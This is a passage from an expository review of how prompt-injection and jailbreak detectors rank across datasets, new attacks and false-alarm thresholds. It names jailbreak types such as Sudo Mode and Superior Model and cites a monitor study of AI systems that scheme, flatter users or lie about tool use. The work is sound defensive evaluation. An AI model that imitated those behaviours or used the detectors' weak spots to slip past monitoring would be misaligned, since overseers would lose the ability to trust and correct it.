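*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a larger reversal. Akinrele and Gowda trained 16 detectors on about 700 prompts from three datasets and scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and averages the result over the two classes. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored worst on held-out prompts, at 0.60, while the best detector scored 0.95. The simple detector was also worst on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests and ordinary instructions.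 But it had the highest score, 0.81, on another unfamiliar set, which mixed injections with benign prompts full of suspicious-looking words.

Part of that reversal comes from the thresholds, which Akinrele and Gowda set using only 149 validation prompts. When they allowed each detector a 5% false-alarm rate on the dataset where the word-frequency detector had ranked first, DeBERTa caught 60% of the attacks and the word-frequency detector caught 54%. This order is doubtful too, because DeBERTa's result had a standard deviation of 37 points across three random splits of the training data.

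### PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard

Which of two off-the-shelf detectors is better also depends on the data. Fomin ran Meta's PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard on his collection without retraining them.

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Recall on jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Recall on indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Recall on password extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% |
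| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 3.0% |

LlamaGuard's recall is 61 points higher than PromptGuard 2's on harmful requests and 20 points lower on jailbreaks. If those were the only two kinds of attack, LlamaGuard would have the higher overall recall whenever harmful requests made up more than 24% of attacks.

LlamaGuard flags over seven times as many benign prompts as PromptGuard 2, which complicates the comparison. This difference can't explain PromptGuard 2's leads, because it achieves them with the stricter threshold. It may explain some of LlamaGuard's lead on harmful requests, but probably not most of it. When Fomin relaxed his probe's threshold, raising its false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 3.0%, its recall on harmful requests rose by 18 points. If PromptGuard 2 gained as much, it would still trail LlamaGuard by more than 40 points.

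PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction looks less impressive because Fomin used the same system message in every prompt. The message gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password. A detector that reacted to this message would catch every prompt, whatever the attacker wrote. ProtectAI's detector also caught 100% of these prompts but only 8% of indirect injections. Both detectors may have reacted to the system message, but these results can't show whether they did.

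Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and his paper compares these products with his own probe. It lists as a contribution that probes beat PromptGuard 2 on indirect injections at equal false-alarm rates. But its figures show the opposite at PromptGuard 2's rate of 0.4%, where the probe caught 20.5% and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Meta products, though neither product's test was strictly leave-one-dataset-out, since either may have trained on some of the same public datasets.

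### Does a detector learn which dataset a prompt came from?

Fomin proposes that a detector can get the label right by recognizing which dataset an example comes from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a detector that learns what Enron emails look like can label them all correctly without learning anything about attacks. This raises its cross-validation score because the test emails resemble the training emails. When Enron is left out of training, the detector has no such rule, and a rule learned from another dataset may give the wrong label.

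The information needed for this shortcut is available. Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse features and 89.1% of the time with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

To find out how much the detectors rely on particular datasets, he examined the weight that the sparse probe gives each feature and calculated

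retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. One feature on Llama kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out, although it was active much more often on attacks than on benign prompts. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

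Fomin warns against concluding that these shortcut features cause the drop in performance. Removing all 14 of them on Llama barely changed the average AUROC on left-out datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to carry much the same information, so a detector without the 14 can still make the same mistakes.

He also tried seven remedies, most of them standard ways to make a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The table shows how much each one changed the overall result on left-out datasets, in percentage points. He tested all but the last on Llama.

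| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalize the detector when a second network can infer the dataset from its internal representation | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
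| Balance attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the shortcut features on Gemma | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap, which is 8 points of AUROC even for the best models. The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions did almost nothing. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing them also removes some of the information used to detect attacks, and can help or hurt a detector depending on the dataset.

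Single-label datasets are only part of the problem. On five datasets with a better mix of attacks and benign prompts, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when Fomin left each dataset out of training than under cross-validation.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the form of the training data affects rankings. Liu tested 15 publicly released detectors on three benchmarks of indirect injection, BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench, setting every threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The last two benchmarks simulate an AI agent that uses tools such as calendars and customer databases. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%.

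PIGuard wasn't an isolated case. Only about half of all detector pairs were in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo, which is what chance would give. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench the figure was nearly two-thirds, but 15 detectors are too few to distinguish that from chance. The order by false-alarm rate was much more stable, with about five in six pairs keeping it between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A developer can therefore learn more from an old test about which detectors will raise false alarms than about which will catch attacks.

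PIGuard's training data explains its success on BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA prompts in the data, though none of the attack strings used in the test. The data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted InjecAgent's instructions in the output of τ-bench's tools, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 56% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the words of an attack didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

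The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, shows the same effect in reverse. Liu found no attack from any of the benchmarks in its training data, but the data included structured tool outputs with instructions planted in them. The detector caught 82% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench, but only 38% on BIPIA. The 15 detectors differ in more than their training data, and Liu could check that data for only two of them. Still, the similarity between an attack's surroundings and the training data seems to predict the detectors' order better than a score on another benchmark does.

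### Leaving out a type of jailbreak

Leaving out an attack type can give much more encouraging results than leaving out a dataset. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT-based detector on all jailbreak types but one, then tested it on the missing type. They repeated this for each of the five most common types.

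| Type left out | Broader group | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior Model (the AI must act as a more powerful model) | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sudo Mode (the AI must act as if the user had full control) | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulate Jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 96% | 0.99 |
| Character Roleplay | Pretending | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical Appeal (a moral argument for breaking the rules) | None | 92% | 0.99 |

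Recall was 98.3% when every type was in training. Hawkins and colleagues say the results for the first three types are nearly perfect because these types belong to one group, so close relatives stay in training when one is left out. Character Roleplay is the most common type, so leaving it out leaves the least training data. Ethical Appeal is the most distinct type, and recall drops the most when it is left out.

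The explanation is plausible, but the drop for Ethical Appeal may be based on very few prompts, since only ten examples of it were labelled at first. Classifiers with a reported accuracy of more than 80% then assigned types to the unlabelled jailbreaks, so some examples of the left-out type may still have been in the training data under another label.

Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from a single collection, as did all the benign prompts. Leaving out one type still left other jailbreaks from that collection in training, so a detector could have done well by recognizing their general style. Hawkins and colleagues tested only BERT on left-out types, because it had been the best of eight detectors on familiar ones, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the other seven would have outperformed it.

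In Fomin's data, training on related datasets helped the probe detect some attacks but not others. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe's recall on them was 71% when he left one at a time out of training, but fell to 45% when he left out both. Leaving out two jailbreak datasets together rather than one at a time lowered accuracy only from 71% to 70%. Detection of LLMail improved by 10 points when he also left out the other two datasets of indirect injections.

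Some attacks are similar enough that leaving one family out of training makes no difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks (2026)* describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. This test is too easy to rank good detectors, and it covers only attacks with the same narrow goal.

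A detector's lead can disappear on harder attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes (2026)* proposes a detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It had an advantage over a simpler detector, which measures predictability within a sliding window, but it only tied or trailed by 1 to 2 points of F1 when the threshold was set without the tested attack family. The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler detector, because its window size was chosen after the fact to be the best for each held-out family.

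A single test on a left-out attack family can also mislead because results can vary widely with the random seed used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization (2026)* left out families of attacks on computer networks and trained each detector with five different seeds. One neural network caught 88% of attacks from a left-out botnet family in one run and none in the other four. A random forest caught over 80% of another left-out family in two runs and about a quarter of it in the other three. A developer who trained each detector only once could have ranked that neural network near the top or at the bottom on botnet attacks.

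## Do detectors keep their order on newly written attacks?

Newly written attacks can change how detectors rank, though by less than you would expect from the best-known published scores. Only the people who train a detector can leave a dataset out of its training. People who download one usually can't tell which public collections its developers used, so one solution is to write new prompts. Young wrote 145 and tested ten detectors on them and on 1,300 prompts from public collections.

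### Two scores for nine detectors

Young reports both scores for nine of the ten detectors. The table's last column is the squared difference between each detector's two ranks.

| Detector | Public prompts | Rank | New prompts | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 1 | 33.8% | 5 | 16 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 2 | 41.5% | 4 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 3 | 46.9% | 3 | 0 |
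| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 4 | 27.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 5 | 24.1% | 9 | 16 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 6 | 51.0% | 1 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 7 | 29.7% | 6 | 1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 8 | 49.7% | 2 | 36 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 9 | 24.8% | 8 | 1 |

Qwen3Guard fell by 57 points, from first place to fifth. Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 108, so for n = 9 detectors

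ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − 648/720 = 0.10

Young doesn't report a rank correlation, so this one and the later ones are calculations from the paper's tables. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.10 means that a detector's score on public prompts barely predicts its score on new ones.

### The two sets contain different mixtures

Both scores are accuracies, so they depend on the share of attacks in the test. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful, while 800 of the 1,300 public prompts (62%) are attacks. A detector that flagged everything would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones, far above all nine detectors.

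(These counts need a correction. The sources Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, whereas the paper gives a total of 1,445. The surplus is 100 benign prompts, and the reported accuracies fit the smaller total. The community LlamaGuard's overall accuracy, for instance, works out at the reported 38.0% with 510 benign prompts and at 42.0% with 610.)

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one, but the different mixture of attacks and benign prompts accounts for about 24 of those 26 points. Across the whole test, it caught 21.8% of attacks and labelled 97.3% of benign prompts correctly. If it had performed at those rates on both sets, its accuracy would have been 50.8% on the public set and 27.0% on the new one.

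The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts a drop of 3 points, so nearly all of its 57-point drop is real. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most ten of those were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new attacks, or 29% to 36%. Subtracting the new attacks it caught from its overall total gives a recall of 90% or 91% on the public attacks.

A fairer comparison ranks the detectors by recall on all 935 attacks.

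| Detector | Benign accuracy | Recall, all attacks | Rank by recall | Rank on new prompts | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64.1% | 57.6% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.3% | 44.9% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
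| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared differences now add up to 48, and the correlation rises to 1 − 288/720 = 0.60. Overall recall includes the new attacks, which could inflate the correlation. But removing them could change the order only by swapping ShieldGemma-2B and Nemotron, which are nearly tied, and the correlation would still be at least 0.57.

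The table also shows why the first correlation was so low. The two best detectors on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, have by far the lowest benign accuracy. They misclassify about a third of benign prompts, which lowers their scores a lot on the public set but hardly at all on the new one. For the other seven detectors, the correlation between the original public scores and the new scores is 0.68.

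Nine detectors are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.7 for the first and from −0.1 to 0.9 for the second. Six of the nine also come in pairs from the same developer and product line, so they provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated detectors would. The data are compatible with public scores being either a fairly good or a poor guide to the order on new attacks.

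### Did the leader really lose its lead?

Some of the reordering remains after the correction. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the public attacks was about 8 percentage points higher than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B's, but it got 19 fewer of the new prompts right. That difference is significant by McNemar's test if the two detectors disagreed on 84 or fewer of the 145 prompts, which seems likely, though Young doesn't give the number. WildGuard got about 11 more of the new prompts right than Qwen3Guard, which could easily be noise. But WildGuard also has slightly better benign accuracy, so a looser threshold for WildGuard doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard lost the lead it had on the public attacks.

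Even so, a buyer who expects new attacks shouldn't automatically reject Qwen3Guard. If future attacks were a mix of Young's public and new ones, Qwen3Guard would catch more than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B as long as less than about 37% of them were new.

Young recommends judging detectors mainly by how little their scores drop on new attacks, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest drop, may be a better choice where new attacks are expected. By the same calculation, Granite would catch more attacks than Qwen3Guard only if about 70% or more of them were new. A detector can also have a small drop because it does poorly on both kinds of attack. LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall barely changed between old and new attacks because it missed nearly four in five of both.

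### Contamination or harder questions?

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have done so well on public prompts because its training data included them or very similar prompts. This contamination would make the public score a test of memory and could put an undeserving detector first.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports a case of contamination. An audit found 899 of the 900 prompts in a public test set in the classifier's training pool, along with 765 of the 900 prompts in an adversarial version of that test. The developers had included both sets as training data, and nobody noticed until they compared the texts directly. The audit looked only for exact matches, apart from differences in capitals and spacing, so it would have missed paraphrases.

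Developers also train on the collections Young used. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small detector on the public collection of real-world jailbreaks that supplied 500 of Young's 800 public attacks.

There is no direct evidence for or against contamination in Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Its description of the data names no public collections and mentions no check for overlap with test sets. Young accepts that the results can't prove contamination, since the new prompts may be a different kind of attack.

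The error rates for different kinds of new prompt support the second explanation. The five hardest groups, totalling 105 prompts, mostly presented requests as research or corporate security work, or were close to the limit of what a policy forbids. Detectors got 77% to 97% of these wrong, depending on the group. The overall scores imply that they got roughly 80% to 90% of the other 40 right, though this figure is approximate because the paper doesn't make clear which detectors the error rates cover. Those 40 included blunt harmful requests, open attempts to override the model's instructions, and a few benign prompts. They were as new as the rest, so the detectors failed because of the harmless-looking context of the harder prompts, not because of new wording alone.

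Some of the hard prompts may not be attacks. One prompt that Young counts as harmful asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, a question a careful person would also ask before cleaning a bathroom. Although the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, a developer with a more permissive policy could reasonably want a detector to allow that question.

This matters especially for Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", for requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. In its developers' tests on one public benchmark, its F1 score was 91.4 with controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 with them counted as safe. On another benchmark, with a more permissive policy, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3. Young doesn't explain how the new test counted this label. If the test counted it as safe or as an unreadable answer, Qwen3Guard's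 33.8% may understate what it would catch with controversial prompts counted as unsafe.

The choice of setting also affects Qwen3Guard's rank on public benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of every competitor, but that average uses whichever setting scored higher on each set. With either setting used for all seven, it averages about 86, slightly behind the best competitor's 87.0.

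Unreadable answers raise a similar problem for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young writes that it allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, but in the results table it caught only 49.9%. The remaining 38% or so are probably answers that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict and counted as errors. This detector and Nemotron sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. If so, a service that blocked every prompt without a readable verdict would catch 87.5% of harmful prompts with Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a higher recall than any in the table. Its rank therefore depends on how the software treats unreadable answers, which has little to do with recognizing attacks.

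### Detectors with known training data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the contamination problem by training their own detectors on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They excluded seven kinds of failure from the training conversations, then tested the detectors on those seven. Only one kind, jailbreaks, is an attack by a user. In the others the AI system itself misbehaves, for example by flattering users to an extreme, lying about the software tools it has used, or scheming, which here means reasoning privately about a hidden harmful goal.

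To check the separation, the researchers had a language model search the training conversations for each of the seven kinds of failure. It reported matches in 7.8% of the conversations for one kind and at most 2.9% for each of the other six. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

They trained a detector from each of six language models and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall, and its last column is the average over the seven unseen kinds. That average is calculated from the individual results because the published averages also include the familiar failures. For Gemma 2 9B, leaving those out lowers the average from 38.8% to 31.3%.

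| Language model | Familiar failures | Unseen jailbreaks | Unseen scheming | Unseen flattery | All seven unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 50.6% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 49.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 32.0% | 24.8% | 55.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 26.5% | 19.1% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
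| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 12.4% | 35.8% | 40.6% | 21.5% |

Recall fell sharply, but the detectors mostly kept their order. By average recall, only the last two changed places, and they were 0.1 points apart. On jailbreaks, only two neighbours swapped, and the rank correlation with the order on familiar failures was 0.94. The correlation was lower for flattery, at 0.77, and for scheming, at 0.66. On scheming, the weakest detector on familiar failures came third. On three kinds of failure, no detector caught more than about 3%, so their order was not meaningful.

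This result supports held-out rankings more than Young's test does, but it covers an easier case. The six detectors share training examples and a training method, and differ only in their underlying language model. A stronger language model probably helps with both familiar and unfamiliar failures. Buyers choose among detectors like Young's, which came from different companies and had different training data and policies.

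Held-out recall was much less informative when the method varied. Feng and colleagues added two checks for unfamiliar material to the Gemma 2 9B detector. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and the other measures how far the conversation's activations are from those of the training data. Recall on familiar failures rose only from 90.8% to 91.1%, or about two conversations in 784, while recall on unseen jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. A developer comparing the two detectors on a held-out test would have had no reason to prefer the modified one. The modified detector had a serious drawback, however, because it flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the original flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to a version with only the activation check cut its false-alarm rate on these conversations from 98.4% to 7.6%.

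The order also depended on what else was in the training data. The researchers added the other six kinds of failure to the training set, still leaving out jailbreaks, and tested on jailbreaks again. The Qwen2.5 32B detector's recall rose from 32.0% to 63.3%, moving it from third place to first. The Gemma 2 27B detector's recall stayed at about 49%, and it fell from first to third.

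## Does the order depend on how many false alarms are allowed?

It does. A detector can rank first when a developer accepts false alarms on 5% of benign prompts and third when the limit is 1%, even if the attacks and scores stay the same. In Young's test, the ranking also changed without new attacks, because the mix of benign prompts changed.

### Three measures on one model

Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors that read a language model's internals with a baseline that reads only the text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced one of the four, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. At each layer of the model, MTK ranks a fixed set of reference prompts, half benign and half harmful, by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It records the average rank of the nearest benign prompts, and flags the new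 prompt if this average changes from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for benign prompts.

GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it were trained on that prompt, with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that go with a refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. The baseline, windowed perplexity, looks for stretches of text that a language model predicts poorly.

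The researchers ran all five detectors on four open chat models and twelve attack families. The attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to these detectors, so the results don't cover attackers who adjust their prompts to get past a detector. The researchers set each threshold on about 1,000 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and measured false alarms on another 500. The table gives the results for Llama-3, averaged over the twelve families.

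| Detector | AUROC | Recall, 1% threshold | Recall, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK ranks first by AUROC and the probe third. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as either MTK or GradSafe, but MTK leads again at 5%. Windowed perplexity almost matches MTK at 1%, although its AUROC is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. It catches every attack in one family whose prompts end in strange strings of characters, but does poorly on attacks written in fluent language.

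Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their table is "not a ranking of detectors". They adapted HiddenDetect and ported GradSafe to every model except Llama-2, and the original developers might have got better results. But the swap between MTK and the probe doesn't depend on a port, because the researchers ran MTK from its released code and trained the probe on the same reference prompts. A looser threshold doesn't explain the probe's lead at the 1% setting either, since the probe flagged 2 of the 500 benign test prompts and MTK flagged 3. At the 5% setting, the actual false-alarm rates were 3.2% for MTK, 3.0% for the probe and 1.3% for GradSafe, so MTK's lead over GradSafe there may be partly due to its looser threshold.

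MTK and the probe swapped order in the same way on Mistral. On Llama-2 the probe led MTK on all three measures, and on Vicuna MTK led on all three. So on two of the four models, the order depends on the false-alarm rate.

MTK's first place by AUROC on Llama-3 may also be partly due to a favorable random seed. The seed determines which reference prompts MTK uses. When the researchers tried about 50 seeds, those in MTK's released configuration gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. The researchers don't say why MTK's developers chose those seeds. With a typical seed, MTK's lead of 0.015 over GradSafe might disappear.

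### How a high AUROC can go with almost no recall

One of the twelve families, SAA, combines a harmful request with a fixed template and a string of odd characters. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 on SAA but catches only 0.2% of SAA prompts at the 5% threshold.

An AUROC of 0.918 means that an SAA prompt scores higher than 91.8% of benign prompts on average. But the detector flagged only 3.2% of the benign test prompts at its threshold, so an attack had to score higher than about 96.8% of them to be caught. Suppose every SAA prompt scored just above the 41st-highest of the 500 benign prompts. Each would outrank 460 of the 500, for an AUROC of 0.92, but the detector would miss them all because its threshold lies between the 16th- and 17th-highest benign scores.

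An AUROC of 0.918 can go with much higher recall if the attack scores are more spread out. If attack and benign scores both followed bell curves of equal width, recall would be about 55% at a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. MTK's recall is so low because its SAA scores are bunched below the threshold.

A small change in the threshold can therefore change recall a great deal. On Llama-2, MTK's recall on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms on 500 benign prompts. At the original threshold, recall was nearly the same (11.2%) on the 850 SAA attacks with different requests, so the bunching isn't just a result of the published prompts all repeating one request. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these 850 attacks, but 96.9% of the same prompts without the strange strings.

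It is possible to work out how high an AUROC must be to guarantee any recall at a given false-alarm rate a. AUROC is the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. At rates below a, recall can't exceed its value at a, and at higher rates it can't exceed 1. So

AUROC ≤ a × (recall at a) + (1 − a)

which rearranges to

recall at a ≥ (AUROC − (1 − a)) / a

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could miss every attack, and one with an AUROC of 0.995 could catch as few as half. The detectors in the Llama-3 table all have AUROCs well below 0.99, so their AUROCs don't guarantee that they catch any attacks at that rate.

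The ranking of two detectors can change with the allowed false-alarm rate only if their curves of recall against false-alarm rate cross. If one curve is higher everywhere, that detector has higher recall at every false-alarm rate and a higher AUROC. If the curves cross, comparing AUROCs can be misleading, as Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance*.

### Other detectors that change places

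Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, found several changes of order between two detectors of prompt injections.

| | PromptGuard | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.874 | 0.765 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| Recall at 0.5% | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Recall at 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

PromptGuard leads by AUROC and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and InjecGuard leads at the other three rates. The last two rows are uncertain, because the test had about 24,000 prompts and a rate of 0.05% allows at most 12 false alarms among them. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test prompts, which they later regretted. But they argue that a detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be usable in practice, so a developer can't rely only on the order measured at 1%, which may not hold at stricter rates.

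Meta's own figures show that a detector with a lower AUROC can catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), PromptGuard 1 has an AUROC of 0.987 on English prompts and a recall of 21.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. One version of PromptGuard 2 has an AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of 97.5%.

Accuracy can be just as misleading. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning generally made classifiers more accurate. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the Llama classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

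The researchers traced the loss to overconfidence. In one example, a Llama model they had not fine-tuned put the probability that a harmless input was unsafe at 9% before reasoning and 99% after. A few such mistakes force the developer to set a very high threshold, so many real attacks fall below it. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning was 80.6% accurate but flagged 15.3% of safe text, far more than most services could accept. Reasoning doesn't always hurt at strict thresholds, though. In a related task, checking whether answers about COVID-19 matched their sources, another model's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

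*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. A general-purpose language model used to judge whether prompts contained injections had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.871 for Jev, a model built to give probabilities. But at 1% false alarms, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks and the judge caught 8.4%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and 86% of its attacks come from BIPIA, so the result may not hold for other attacks. The judge's probabilities came from its written answers rather than its internal scores, which may have contributed to its low recall. Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence often takes only a few distinct values, too few to set a strict threshold precisely.

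### When the benign traffic changes

Each comparison so far rests on the assumption that a threshold set for 5% false alarms gives roughly 5% in use. Whether it does depends on the benign prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of human-written instructions. MTK's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model.

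On Llama-2, changing the prompts used to set the threshold also changed the order.

| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

MTK has the highest recall when thresholds are set on Dolly, but it then flags nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts. When thresholds are set on ToxicChat, MTK drops to third on the same attacks. But on Llama-3, MTK, the probe and GradSafe keep the same order with either set of thresholds.

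MTK and the probe both have Dolly prompts among their benign reference examples, and they give other Dolly prompts lower scores than they give real users' prompts. A threshold set on Dolly is therefore too low for real users. The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the difference, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK fewer false alarms. The problem also affects detectors that don't use Dolly as a reference. Thresholds set on Dolly produced more than 5% false alarms on WildChat in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models.

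This makes some of MTK's published results look less impressive. Zhang and colleagues reported 95% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate on Llama-2, with benign prompts from Dolly. On Vicuna, they reported 85% recall against attacks adapted to MTK. If they set the Vicuna threshold on Dolly too, it would probably flag about a quarter of real users' benign prompts, as the Dolly threshold did in Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Vicuna.

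Thresholds can fail even when the change in benign inputs is narrower. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies guardrails for AI agents. One threshold in the study raised no alarms on 192 benign replies. After the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

For detectors that read activations, updating the language model can have the same effect even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model. In one case, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Across the 18 cases in their main comparison, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. AUROC depends only on the order of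 the scores, so raising every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged, even if many benign prompts then cross the threshold. A model update could therefore change how such a probe ranks against a detector that reads only text, even though neither detector changed.

### Replacing 200 reference examples

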